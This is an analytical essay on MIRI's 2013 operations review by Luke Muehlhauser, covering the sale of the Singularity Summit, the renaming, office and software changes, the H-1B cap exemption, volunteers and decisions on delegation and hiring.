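# MIRI's Review of Its Operations in 2013

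## How the Singularity Institute became MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. From its founding in 2000 until early 2013, it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, or Singularity Institute for short. On 20 December 2013, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, published the first part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, which covers operations. Operations here means the office, software, payroll, visas and record-keeping that an organization needs before it can carry out any project.

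Muehlhauser said that MIRI had become much better at getting things done, mainly by getting more out of its existing staff. But he thought the improvement had taken too much time from its two executives, himself and Louie Helm. Because they spent that time on operations, he said, MIRI had made less progress than he wanted on systematic experiments and on metrics for whether it was achieving its goals.

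He planned six posts on operations, outreach, strategic and expository research, Friendly AI research, fundraising, and a strategic plan for mid-2014. The later parts appeared in 2014. He called the review personal because MIRI's staff disagreed among themselves and he would usually speak only for himself. He also called it mostly qualitative because MIRI had not yet found numbers that tracked its real goals. Most of the evidence in the post is therefore his own account of how he managed MIRI.

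Muehlhauser started his review from a "big strategic shift" eight months earlier. He did not recount the events that led to it, which had begun two years before.

### Three lines of work and a new director

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to create a "Friendly" self-improving AI, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary chronology. By 2011 the institute was doing research, training people in rational thinking, and running the Singularity Summit, a public conference it had held every year since 2006. In its strategic plan of August 2011, the institute noted that the Summit was starting to make a profit, and proposed to find corporate sponsors and perhaps take it to Australia.

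Michael Vassar, who had run the institute since 2009, resigned that autumn. Helm arrived as director of development in September, and Muehlhauser became executive director in November. Muehlhauser had joined as an intern in April and had never managed an organization. Late that year, Singularity University, a California teaching organization for leaders interested in fast-moving technologies, asked to buy the Summit.

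### Karnofsky's critique and the reply

On 11 May 2012, seven months before the sale, the institute received its most thorough outside review. Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on the discussion site Less Wrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. Much of his essay concerned AI, but in one section he asked whether the institute was an organization worth betting on. Karnofsky thought he had to address this because the institute's mission was "not about repeating activities that have worked in the past" and donors had little to go on except the general competence of its people.

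He listed six complaints, which a follow-up post on the same site, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, reproduces in full. Two, weak public arguments and a lack of impressive endorsements, concerned the institute's case about AI. The other four concerned how the institute was run.

Karnofsky's most important criticism for the 2013 review was that the institute resisted feedback loops. Charities often lack the fairly quick feedback that businesses get from customers, so they have to build their own tests. Karnofsky saw "no clear metrics or goals by which SI is committing to be measured", apart from basic ones like designing a new website and vague ones like publishing more papers. He suggested that the institute try for achievements outsiders would recognize, such as commercially viable inventions.

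Karnofsky also thought the institute's activities did not match its goal of developing the theory of Friendly AI. Its core staff seemed to spend most of their time on Less Wrong posts, rationality training and popular writing, and they published little per person. He also complained that staff and supporters appeared to think they were unusually rational without having the accomplishments to show for it. He expected this belief to do practical harm, because people who hold it blame disagreement on their critics' poor reasoning and hire people who already share their views.

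Karnofsky's last complaint was about the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. He considered a loss of that size a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public account of it. He thought the new leaders, Muehlhauser and Helm, were an improvement but too new to outweigh the institute's record.

After reading a draft, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that the complaints were generally either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favor.

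In a longer reply on Less Wrong, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a strategic plan, a donor database and monthly progress reports, all of which it had previously lacked in working form. Staff shared logs of their work. The institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people checked them regularly. Managers had begun to follow the accountant's advice after years of ignoring it. He presented these changes as bringing the institute only to a basic level of function.

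Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser then disagreed in public about why all this had taken eleven years. Yudkowsky said the improvements had required more funding than the institute used to have. Muehlhauser pointed out that many of them had cost almost nothing and came almost directly from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. In his view, the institute had lacked good judgment more than money. Yudkowsky later clarified that he had meant only that he had been unable to run the organization himself, and that the money had kept it going until someone arrived who could.

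The list of reforms may not be entirely reliable. In May 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that the institute was tracking the costs of its major projects in detail wherever it could, but in MIRI's *2013 in Review* he recalled being unable to estimate project costs in mid-2012 because nobody had tracked them. Perhaps the tracking covered only a few projects, but the earlier account still seems too optimistic. The list also did little to answer the complaint about feedback loops, because Karnofsky already knew about the strategic plan and the monthly updates when he wrote and had said they were not enough.

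### The sale of the Summit

In mid-2012 the institute decided to open negotiations with Singularity University and, provisionally, to do less outreach. The cut in outreach depended on the deal. Muehlhauser wrote in the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the institute would have kept running the Summit if the deal had fallen through. Karnofsky's critique cannot have prompted the sale, since the buyer had approached the institute months earlier, but the result did partly close the gap he had criticized between the institute's goals and its activities.

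The institute held its last Summit as owner in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October 2012. On 6 December, Singularity University announced that it had acquired the conference, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would continue under a new name and help produce some later Summits. Singularity University wanted a broader event built around its own courses, including biotechnology, energy and entrepreneurship, but had not scheduled one when Muehlhauser reviewed MIRI's outreach a year later.

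In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser called this the biggest shift in operations since the Summit began. He wrote that the institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, and that its community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers if the institute could afford to hire them.

Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". They did not pay for daily operations, so Muehlhauser still had to ask donors to fund those. The institute opened MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012) on the day the sale became public, with $115,000 from major donors to match other gifts.

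Neither party gave a price for the Summit in its announcement, and the price can't be determined from the available tax data. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of figures extracted from the institute's returns, lists nothing under "sales of assets" for 2010 and 2011, then $332,324 for 2012 and $365,806 for 2013. These two amounts, about $698,000 in total, may include payment for the Summit, but the extracts do not identify the assets sold. The line evidently covers other transactions too, because it shows a loss of $129,329 in 2014, when MIRI had no conference left to sell.

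In the same figures, the institute's income from "program services" was $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012, or 30 and 18 percent of revenue, but only $1,203 in 2013. The obvious explanation is the loss of ticket sales from the Summit, the large annual event it had given up. A two-day pass for 2012 cost $635 in early August, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Total spending also fell by almost half, from $1.31 million to $702,000.

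It had also lost Amy Willey, its chief operating officer, who had organized the Summits of 2010, 2011 and 2012. She had come to the institute as an intern in 2009 and, by the account in Timelines, uncovered the theft that Karnofsky later wrote about. Toward the end of 2012 she married and moved to Michigan, where her husband's company was. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) Muehlhauser gave the move and the sale as the reasons she would not be working with MIRI in 2013, and credited her with a significant part in turning it into a mature organization. His review of the year's operations does not mention her departure, although an institute that starts rebuilding its operations without its chief operating officer will probably need more of its other executives' time.

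### A new name and a separate center

The sale required the institute to change its name so that nobody would confuse it with Singularity University. On 30 January 2013 it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI said that in its market research, researchers in particular had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. They had also warned that an organization's activities change over time, so its name should be general. MIRI cited the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study as models. The new name was also easy to spell and pronounce, and it suited the move toward technical research. MIRI later added the new name to its older web pages, so the page for the December 2012 fundraiser now uses it, even though the institute had not yet chosen it at the time.

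The institute spun off its rationality training more slowly. It had been preparing a separate group for this work, and in May 2012, three days before Karnofsky's essay appeared, it named the group the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR had a website by the time of the July newsletter from MIRI (2012). In August, Muehlhauser told the institute's donors that their gifts would help finish launching CFAR. MIRI reported that by January 2013 CFAR was a separate tax-exempt charity and relied entirely on its own funding. Its executive director, Anna Salamon, had been a research fellow at the institute. CFAR filed its own tax return for 2013, the Center for Applied Rationality's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*.

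### The strategy of April 2013

That left research. From January to March 2013, MIRI's staff spent dozens of hours on planning and consulted more than twenty outside advisers. The resulting plan, published in April as *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (2013), was to put less effort into public outreach and give priority to the mathematics of Friendly AI, MIRI's term for an AI that keeps humane values stable while improving itself. This was the "big strategic shift" from which Muehlhauser later counted his eight months.

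MIRI gave two sensible reasons for cutting outreach: it was not clear that more of it would do much good, and institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, whose prestige MIRI could not match, were taking up the subject. But Muehlhauser described the cut in the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* as largely a continuation of the provisional decision of mid-2012, so the planning of early 2013 seems to have mostly confirmed that decision.

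MIRI considered two alternatives to mathematical research. Expository work, which explains what specialists already know, had been useful, but a survey article and a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom were forthcoming and would cover much of the same material. Strategic work, on how AI might develop and what anyone could do about it now, still seemed valuable, but very few people had the knowledge to do it, and newcomers could not easily catch up because much of the existing analysis was not written down.

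MIRI divided Friendly AI research into mathematical problems, which could already be stated precisely, and philosophical problems, which still needed a precise statement. How to extrapolate human values was a philosophical problem. The Löbian obstacle, a difficulty from mathematical logic that arises when a system reasons about modified versions of itself, was a mathematical one. A precisely stated problem can attract a mathematician who has no interest in AI risk. As evidence, MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance on the institute's blog. This one episode shows that good mathematicians would look at the work, but not that they would take it up.

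The draft grew out of a week-long workshop in November 2012, at which four people developed a new probabilistic logic. MIRI now planned several more workshops, most with four to eight participants and a cost of about $5,000 each, as well as visits by outside researchers. It might or might not hire mathematicians. Small workshops let it test cheaply how best to produce such research before it committed to salaries, an approach it called "Lean Nonprofit".

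The strategy contained no plan for operations, although workshops and visiting fellows create a lot of operational work, such as finding rooms and getting foreign researchers into the country. MIRI was taking on this work after Willey had left and with most of the Summit money set aside for researchers.

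## What MIRI changed in its operations

In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser defined operations capacity as the "ability to efficiently execute a wide range of programs and projects". He treated research capacity as a separate subject and left it for a later part of the review. A group of strong mathematicians might have a lot of research capacity but still struggle to organize a workshop.

Muehlhauser said that MIRI's operations staff stayed roughly the same size in 2013. Malo Bourgon had gone full-time near the end of 2012, but he was already working nearly full-time as a contractor. Alex Vermeer became full-time during 2013, and his extra hours made up for those of a colleague who left in mid-March. Muehlhauser therefore attributed any increase in what MIRI got done to better processes. His count leaves out Willey, whose departure left MIRI with one fewer senior operations person than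 in mid-2012.

### A task in mid-2012

Muehlhauser describes how hard it was to get something ordinary done at MIRI in mid-2012. A task would require setting up two other things first, which took four documents that MIRI did not have. He could not easily pay someone else to write them because MIRI had no central record of the information they required, so he had to remember it or phone people. One document needed a figure from the payroll system, which had again failed to load the report. Another needed project costs, which nobody had tracked.

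Each of these gaps was small, but the task needed every item, so any one gap could delay it. If a job depends on six things and each is ready nine times out of ten, all six will be ready only about half the time. The lack of a central record was probably the worst gap, because it also limited who could do the work. A contractor can't fill in a form when the information is only in the executive director's memory.

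Fixing one gap therefore achieves little while the others remain, and the benefits tend to appear together once most of the gaps are fixed. This makes it more plausible that the improvements Muehlhauser lists, mostly office software, could have made a real difference.

### The office, the board and the software

MIRI moved to a larger office in downtown Berkeley, two and a half blocks from the University of California campus and half a block from a regional rail station. Muehlhauser said this made it easier for staff to work together, meet visitors and host research workshops. MIRI had just decided to bring mathematicians in for a week at a time.

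MIRI also held fewer board meetings. The board received a monthly PDF "snapshot" and made only the highest-level decisions. Executives made the rest themselves or with committees that included particular board members. Muehlhauser thought MIRI should go further in this direction. The arrangement saves time but makes the board more dependent on what the executives choose to report, which is a real drawback after the 2009 theft. The regular checks of the bank accounts probably protected against another theft better than frequent meetings would have.

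MIRI tried several time-tracking programs and settled on Harvest. It used Harvest to record the hours of staff and contractors and to estimate how much time each major project took. This partly filled the gap in cost records from the mid-2012 example, since labor is a large part of a small research institute's costs. MIRI managed some projects, especially those with contractors, in another program, Basecamp.

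MIRI kept its donations in a database called DonorTools and its contacts in a separate program, Highrise. It used a few custom scripts to link the two to each other and to some of its web pages, so that a donation could update a fundraiser's progress bar. This made it easier for staff to track gifts and keep in touch with donors and potential workshop attendees. Muehlhauser called the database "pretty accurate".

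MIRI switched its payroll from Paychex and Wells Fargo, which he described as popular but broken, to ZenPayroll, a newer service he was delighted with. In smaller changes, staff began recording expenses by emailing photographs of receipts, and signing contracts online instead of faxing or mailing them. MIRI also consolidated its web domains and hosting, and changed the services it used for its newsletter and blog comments.

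Muehlhauser listed backups and security separately because they made MIRI less likely to lose its work rather than more efficient. MIRI set up full off-site backups and began using a password manager. It also tried Silent Circle, an encrypted communication service, a month before Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. The attempt failed because the phone software was buggy and the email service never materialized.

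He put new formal policies in the same group, some of which MIRI needed to buy certain kinds of insurance. MIRI's *Document Retention and Destruction Policy*, which is on its website, sets rules for how long to keep records, partly to prevent accidental destruction. It was probably not one of the new policies, because its text calls the organization the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence", which looks like the result of someone replacing "Singularity Institute" throughout an older document.

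### The exemption from the visa cap

The most important item on the list may be a legal one. American employers often hire foreign professionals on an H-1B, a temporary work visa for jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field. Congress limits new H-1B workers to 65,000 a year, plus another 20,000 who hold a master's degree or higher from an American university. Once the year's places run out, employers subject to the cap cannot bring in new workers on this visa.

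Under a 2000 law, the H-1B cap does not apply to people who work at universities, university-affiliated nonprofits, or nonprofit or government research organizations. Aytes (2006), in *Guidance Regarding Eligibility for Exemption from the H-1B Cap Based on §103*, explained the law to immigration officers on behalf of the federal agency that decides these cases. Aytes wrote that Congress thought such institutions directly benefited the country and wanted them to have "a continuous supply of H-1B workers without numerical limitation".

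In 2013, a nonprofit still counted as a research organization if it was "primarily engaged" in basic or applied research, which could be in the sciences, social sciences or humanities and did not need a commercial purpose. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) loosened this test in January 2025, when its *Modernizing H-1B Requirements, Providing Flexibility in the F-1 Program* (2024) took effect and required only that research be a "fundamental activity" of the organization. In August 2026, nonprofit research organizations were still exempt from the H-1B cap, and the additional $103,265 charge proposed in DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would not apply to their exempt petitions.

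MIRI won its exemption in 2013, and its change of strategy probably helped. An official might reasonably have doubted that research was MIRI's main activity when it still ran the Summit and trained people in rationality.

Muehlhauser said the exemption greatly expanded the pool of people MIRI could hire, but MIRI first used it to obtain H-1B visas for two existing staff members, Bourgon and Vermeer, who did much of its operations work. The exemption depends on where a person works, so it isn't limited to researchers, although the job must still qualify for the visa. Vermeer moved to Berkeley in 2013, and Muehlhauser reported that the move had raised productivity as expected. Bourgon was to move in 2014.

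Bourgon, at least, stayed connected with MIRI, and his name is on the first page of its *Form 990* (2025), the tax return for 2024. He might have stayed without the visa, since he had worked for MIRI before getting it, but the visa removed an obvious obstacle.

### Volunteers and contractors

Muehlhauser was less sure about MIRIvolunteers.org, the site MIRI had set up to organize its volunteers. It ran on a platform called YouTopia, which MIRI used to hand out tasks and encourage people to do them. More than 450 people had signed up, and together they did about 25 hours of work a month throughout 2013.

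That comes to a little over three minutes per person per month. The true average was probably somewhat higher, though still low, because the list was presumably shorter at the start of the year. The total for the year was 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. MIRI's contractors worked more than 2,500 hours in 2013, which is over eight times as much and more than one full-time employee works in a year.

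Of the volunteers who received an announcement of a new task, 19 percent clicked on it, which Muehlhauser found surprisingly high. If the announcements went to everyone on the list, about 85 people looked at a typical task, and most of them must have done little or nothing. Muehlhauser wrote that many volunteer projects moved slowly or not at all.

Some volunteers also did much more than the average suggests, and a few of them could be worth more to MIRI than several hundred people on a volunteer list. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser thanked Frank White for his work on a French translation of *Facing the Singularity*. Some technical terms had no French equivalent, and White often reworded the sentence to avoid inventing a word.

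Muehlhauser concluded that it was "at least not obvious" that the site made MIRI more efficient, given the time staff spent building it and keeping volunteers interested. Whether it did depends on how much time that was, which he did not say. For example, 300 hours of useful volunteer work would be a good return on 50 hours of staff time, but if the site took 300 hours of staff time, MIRI would have done better to do the work itself.

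Muehlhauser hoped to learn more from a project to turn Yudkowsky's *Sequences*, a long series of essays on rationality, into an electronic book. MIRI planned to release it in 2014 but didn't do so until March 2015. Muehlhauser did not explain the delay, so it may have had nothing to do with the volunteers. MIRI's new strategy probably reduced its need for volunteers, because few people can contribute to research in mathematical logic in their spare time.

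### How well the claim holds up

Some of what Muehlhauser listed for 2013 was not entirely new. Donor records, a Berkeley office and the tracking of project costs had also appeared eleven months earlier, in the January 2013 newsletter, where he wrote that the institute's effectiveness "grew by leaps and bounds" in 2012. He credited this partly to the institute's "first comprehensive donor database", a new office that was busy every day, and a system that tracked the predicted benefits of all major projects as well as their costs.

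An innocent explanation is that an organization can build a database one year and connect it to other programs the next, or rent an office and then outgrow it. But it is hard to tell how much of the progress belongs to each year, because Muehlhauser wrote that getting things done had become noticeably easier "compared to mid-2012", a year and a half earlier. If his newsletter was right, some of the improvement must have come in the second half of 2012.

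Ordinary tasks might also have become easier partly because MIRI had less to do with the Summit and CFAR gone. I would not expect this to explain all of the improvement, since doing less would not fix a payroll system or create missing documents.

MIRI documented the later history of only one improvement, the donor database. In the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, published in spring 2014, Muehlhauser warned that his totals might not match earlier estimates because staff had just spent "a lot of time" filling gaps in the database. He updated the post on 16 April after further changes to the records. A year later, in MIRI's review of 2014, he wrote that staff still occasionally found and corrected old errors.

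So the 2012 database was less comprehensive than he had said, and the linked version of 2013 still had gaps. The gaps mattered because MIRI used the same records to count returning and new donors. But old mistakes usually come to light because someone is checking, so the corrections are a sign that MIRI was using the database seriously.

MIRI also switched to accrual accounting in 2014. This method records income when an organization earns it or receives a firm promise of it, and expenses when the organization incurs them, regardless of the payment date. Muehlhauser had previously summarized fundraising from March to February, because gifts from the winter fundraiser often arrived as late as February. The switch made it easier for him to review a calendar year but harder to compare it with earlier years.

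He reported further gains in 2014. Operations took up a smaller share of staff time, which left more for expanding the research program, and new policies and services made MIRI more resilient to staff turnover, cyberattacks and swings in income. He gave no figures, although MIRI had been using a time-tracking program since 2013, and such a program could measure the share of staff time spent on operations.

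Better processes had let MIRI's small staff do more, but in 2014 they were not enough for what MIRI wanted to do. Muehlhauser wrote in the same review that the research program had grown less than he wanted that year, mostly because MIRI lacked the staff to start new recruitment efforts. He was looking for more operations staff, and in the meantime had contracted one person to help run MIRI's network of local research groups and another to help organize the next summer's workshops.

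There is little outside evidence about these changes. ProPublica has figures from MIRI's tax filings for 2010 onward, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to returns going back to 2000 and to an independent accountant's review of 2012. A review involves less checking than a full audit, and this one covers the year before most of the changes. Tax returns can't show whether it had become easier to get things done at the office, but they can confirm simple facts. For example, MIRI's return for 2014 gives an address on Addison Street in Berkeley, which fits Muehlhauser's description of the office.

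Unlike the other changes, the visa exemption needed a government agency's approval, but the agency was deciding what kind of organization MIRI was and had no reason to assess its efficiency. Karnofsky's critique addressed efficiency but predated these changes.

The nearest thing to a second opinion comes from Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in June 2015. That month, in reply to a question on the Effective Altruism Forum about the institute's past mistakes, he listed lessons that Muehlhauser had tried to pass on to him, beginning with a constant drive to "systematize, automate, and outsource the busywork". This is weak evidence that the changes worked, because Soares was an insider and had been in the job for less than two weeks, but it suggests that Muehlhauser still believed in them a year and a half later.

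## What the improvements cost in executive time

Muehlhauser regretted how much of this work he and Helm had done themselves. He wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the improvements had taken a lot of personal effort from the two executives for most of the year, but that Bourgon, with some help from Vermeer, had done most of the testing and setup in the previous few months.

He said this effort had an especially high opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best other use of that time. Many people can compare payroll services, but few at MIRI could set its strategy, lead its fundraising or build its research program.

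Muehlhauser claimed that MIRI could have made the same improvements with fewer executive hours, but he did not say how many hours they took. Whether he was right depends on who else could have done the work. A large number of hours would not by itself prove that he had made a mistake, because some of the work saves time later. A working payroll system, for example, takes time to set up once and saves time every month afterward.

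### Who else could have done the work

In the Friendly AI part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser listed MIRI's five full-time staff at the end of 2013: himself, Helm (deputy director), Yudkowsky (research fellow), Bourgon (program manager) and Vermeer (program management analyst). He counted everyone except Yudkowsky as operations staff. Two of those four, Muehlhauser and Helm, were the executives, so they could hand operations work only to Bourgon, Vermeer and the contractors.

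Early in the year they also had an executive assistant, Ioven Fables. In *MIRI's April newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2013) wrote that Fables would step down that month because MIRI's move to technical research meant it no longer needed a full-time assistant. He credited Fables with a major part in making MIRI more robust and efficient over the previous 11 months. He later dated the departure to mid-March.

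MIRI gave up an executive assistant at an odd time. Willey had already left, and its executives were about to run short of time. Vermeer's hours eventually replaced those of Fables but rose only in the second half of 2013, so the executives probably had less help in the spring and early summer. MIRI held its longest workshop of the year, three weeks with 12 participants, in April.

Muehlhauser named three things he could have done differently, which did not include keeping an assistant. He thought he could have recognized by mid-2012 that MIRI would keep needing technically skilled operations support, and recruited harder for it. But he was not sure that more recruiting would have helped.

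MIRI had already found someone with the right skills. Bourgon had studied electrical, software and systems engineering at the University of Guelph in Ontario and had started working for MIRI in early 2012, according to its announcement four years later, *MIRI has a new COO*. There, MIRI credited him, alone or with Vermeer, with putting together nearly every system and piece of software it used. He had also set up the immigration process that let it hire researchers from overseas. People tend to be generous when they announce a promotion, but this is still good evidence that Bourgon could do the kind of work that had occupied the executives.

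Muehlhauser's second suggestion is therefore the most convincing. He thought he should have acted sooner to give Bourgon more responsibility and help him outsource his other duties. MIRI would not have had to search for anyone, and by early 2013 the executives had seen about a year of Bourgon's work. Doing the same with Vermeer would have been harder because of the projects he was running.

Muehlhauser also thought he should have delegated more in general. For example, he had personally run the on-site logistics for some of the research workshops to "make sure everything went well", and now thought he should have left more of this to others, even if they had done it a little worse. MIRI held five workshops in 2013, lasting seven weeks in total, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford hosted one of those weeks. If he ran logistics for even half of the other six weeks, that would be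 a noticeable part of his year.

Muehlhauser had some reason to be careful. MIRI was using the workshops to find researchers to hire, and a badly run week could have put off those it most wanted. When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were to have come, the median answer was 8.5 out of 10, but this can't show whether the workshops would have gone worse under someone else. He may also have lacked a good substitute in Berkeley. Bourgon coordinated MIRI's first workshops but had not yet moved there, and Fables had left.

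### The decision not to hire

For 2014, Muehlhauser planned to delegate more and to help Helm, Bourgon and Vermeer do the same. He did not intend to hire more full-time operations staff unless MIRI significantly expanded its operations in a way that required them. He wrote that MIRI agreed with GiveWell that hiring to build capacity is difficult and risky, and he thought the risk was unnecessary in this case.

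GiveWell made this argument in August 2013 in *We can't (simply) buy capacity*, a reply to people who asked why it did not just hire more staff, since it had the money. A new employee saves time only if senior staff can rely on the work. Senior staff first have to train the employee, check the results and give feedback, so hiring often reduces what an organization can do in the short term. Some hires had taken up more of GiveWell's time than they saved.

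GiveWell also found it very hard to predict who would do well. Résumés and short interviews had been almost useless. Some of its best employees had looked borderline, and some apparent stars had been a poor fit. It preferred trial periods, but these took up staff time too. Hiring could take 6 to 12 months or more from the start of a search to the new employee's first day, and by then the work might have changed.

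GiveWell offered little evidence beyond its own experience, partly because it could not discuss individual employees. But its estimate of the delay, if about right, supports Muehlhauser's doubt about recruiting in 2012. If he had started looking in mid-2012, the new hire would have arrived between the end of that year and mid-2013. The executives would then have spent part of 2013 on training, and much of the benefit would have come in 2014.

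GiveWell made an exception for clearly defined work that resembles work elsewhere, because a résumé is a better guide for such work. It had outsourced its bookkeeping and some simple web development with much less trouble. The exception did not cover managing contractors, because a manager has to know the organization well enough to judge the contractors' work.

Much of what MIRI needed seems to fall under this exception. Many organizations run a payroll, back up their files or connect a donor database to a web page, and a competent contractor could do any of these from a clear description. But in mid-2012 MIRI had no such description, and Muehlhauser kept much of the necessary information in his head. Someone who knew MIRI well first had to work out what it needed. GiveWell at this stage did the work itself until it understood the work well enough to hand over, so MIRI's executives probably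 could not have avoided all of the effort.

By December 2013 they had done much of it, and Muehlhauser wrote that these tasks had become much easier to outsource. GiveWell's exception therefore covered more of MIRI's work than it had 18 months earlier, so GiveWell's argument was a weaker reason not to hire. A better reason was that Bourgon was now doing the work, so MIRI had less need for a new person. GiveWell also called hiring one of the most important things it did and said its successful hires had been worth the effort many times over, so it was not arguing that organizations should avoid hiring.

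### Whether MIRI could afford more staff

Muehlhauser did not say that MIRI lacked the money for another operations salary. In the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he gave approximate figures for donations from March 2013 through February 2014:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Individual donors not listed below, with corporate matching | $690,000 |
| Jed McCaleb, in the cryptocurrency XRP | $525,000 |
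| Peter Thiel | $250,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 |
| Investling, in goods or services | $89,000 |
| "Give for Free" programs, mainly a MIRI credit card | $5,000 |
| Grants, apart from Google Grants | $0 |

These add up to about $1.66 million. Muehlhauser estimated that funding had grown by about 75 percent in a year, but he warned against relying on the comparison. Some supporters had previously bought Summit tickets instead of donating, and some of the 2012 donations had been for CFAR. Without McCaleb's gift, the growth would have been roughly 20 percent or less.

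McCaleb had created Mt. Gox, a Bitcoin exchange, and Ripple, the payment system that uses XRP. In *Want to help MIRI by investing in XRP?*, MIRI (2014) said his gift was the largest it had ever received, valued at the exchange rate when he gave it. By 27 March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for some $227,000. The whole holding would have been worth about $900,000 at that price, but the price was volatile. MIRI counted the gift as 2013 income but did not announce it until 18 January 2014, so it almost certainly came too late to save the executives any time in 2013.

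Even without McCaleb's gift and the in-kind donations, MIRI raised just over $1 million, more than the $702,000 it spent in 2013, so it could probably have paid for one more operations employee. But in early 2013 the executives could not be sure of this income, and GiveWell thought predictable funding mattered more for hiring than cash on hand.

MIRI was nevertheless willing to hire researchers after a single large gift. It said that McCaleb's donation and its winter fundraiser should pay for the beginnings of a full-time Friendly AI team. In March, MIRI (2014) announced in *Recent Hires at MIRI* that Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares would work on Friendly AI theory, and that Robby Bensinger would work part-time on describing open problems. Money limited how many people MIRI could employ, but MIRI decided not to hire for operations mainly because of its priorities.

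### The staff shortage of 2014

Some of Muehlhauser's later advice seems to conflict with that decision. In the Friendly AI part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, published in early 2014, he told research institutes not to be afraid of a high ratio of operations staff to researchers. He thought people with operations talent, including executives, were easier to find than Friendly AI researchers, so an institute should hire enough of them to free its researchers from grant proposals, event planning and bibliographies. At the end of 2013, MIRI had four operations staff for every researcher, and he thought having fewer would have been a mistake.

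The two positions are compatible because good operations staff can be easier to find than researchers and still be hard to hire. Muehlhauser's advice was also about protecting researchers' time, while in December he had been worried about executives' time. MIRI had only one full-time researcher in 2013. It had three after Fallenstein and Soares joined in April 2014, and Muehlhauser had expected the ratio to fall this way.

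In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had tested its new focus and "now it is time to scale". MIRI wanted to produce more research, recruit more researchers and raise $1.7 million that year. It was also looking for a full-time director of development to help with fundraising, about six months after Muehlhauser had written that he did not plan to hire.

Muehlhauser said MIRI lacked the staff for this growth. In a footnote to MIRI's review of 2014, published in March 2015, he wrote that he was still looking for operations staff, specifically fundraising staff, who would free more of his time for the research program, and one or more additional executives. MIRI had raised $1,237,557 in 2014, far short of its goal, after deciding to put recruitment ahead of fundraising.

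The decision of December 2013 may still have been right despite the shortage, because Muehlhauser had allowed for more staff if MIRI expanded its operations. MIRI did expand them somewhat, by starting a program of local research groups, which had grown to 14 active groups by the time of the 2014 review, and by taking part in a new one-day fundraiser. But it held only one research workshop in 2014, down from five. MIRI needed people senior enough to raise money and recruit researchers, but it was probably right that it did not need another person to manage its payroll and software, since operations took up a smaller share of staff time than before.

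But if it takes 6 to 12 months to hire someone, an organization that waits until it needs more staff will go without them for about that long. Muehlhauser already knew in December 2013 that executive time was scarce, and by spring 2014 he expected to spend more of his own time on fundraising. He should probably have started looking for senior help earlier.

### Bourgon's rise to chief executive

Bourgon eventually provided much of that help. In May 2014 he led MIRI's part in SV Gives, the one-day fundraiser, which brought in $171,575 in donations and prizes. At least $61,330 of this came from outside MIRI's usual donors. Muehlhauser had wanted the executives to have more time for jobs such as fundraising, and Bourgon did some of that work for them.

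Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 for a research position at GiveWell. His successor, Soares, made Bourgon chief operating officer and second-in-command in March 2016. Bourgon took over finances, events and supervision of the operations staff. Soares expected this to free up more of his own time for strategy, recruiting, fundraising and research, which is nearly what Muehlhauser had wanted in 2013.

Bourgon became chief executive in 2023 after a trial period that began in February, and Vermeer replaced him as chief operating officer. In MIRI's announcement, Soares said the change largely recognized how things already worked, because Bourgon had been running MIRI day to day for many years. This supports Muehlhauser's regret about not relying on him sooner, although Bourgon was a recent graduate in early 2013 and the executives could not have known how well he would do. MIRI's staff page *Malo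 Bourgon* still listed him as Chief Executive Officer in August 2026.

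## Why MIRI made little progress on measuring its work

Muehlhauser wanted MIRI to measure the kinds of progress it cared about and to test its plans by experiment. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he wrote that it had made little progress on either "until very recently". He thought the time he and Helm spent on operations had also held this work back.

### The Lean Nonprofit

He had set out the idea in April 2013 in MIRI's *The Lean Nonprofit*, where he asked whether charities could use the methods of *The Lean Startup*, a business book by Eric Ries. Ries advised new companies to release the simplest product that would teach them something, use experiments to find out what customers wanted, and change strategy when the results showed they should. The founder of the shoe seller Zappos, for example, began by photographing the stock of local shops. When someone ordered a pair online, he bought it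 from the shop at full price. This could never have grown into a large business, but it was a cheap way to learn whether people would buy shoes online.

A company can judge such experiments by whether customers pay. Muehlhauser saw that a charity can't, because it may grow while drifting from its mission. His example was World Vision, which got good press and a lower overhead ratio by sending surplus Super Bowl T-shirts to Zambia, though this was probably not an efficient way to help people. He thought a charity could keep its mission fixed and use quick experiments to choose how to pursue it. This works only if the charity has something to measure in place of sales, and MIRI made little progress on finding such a measure.

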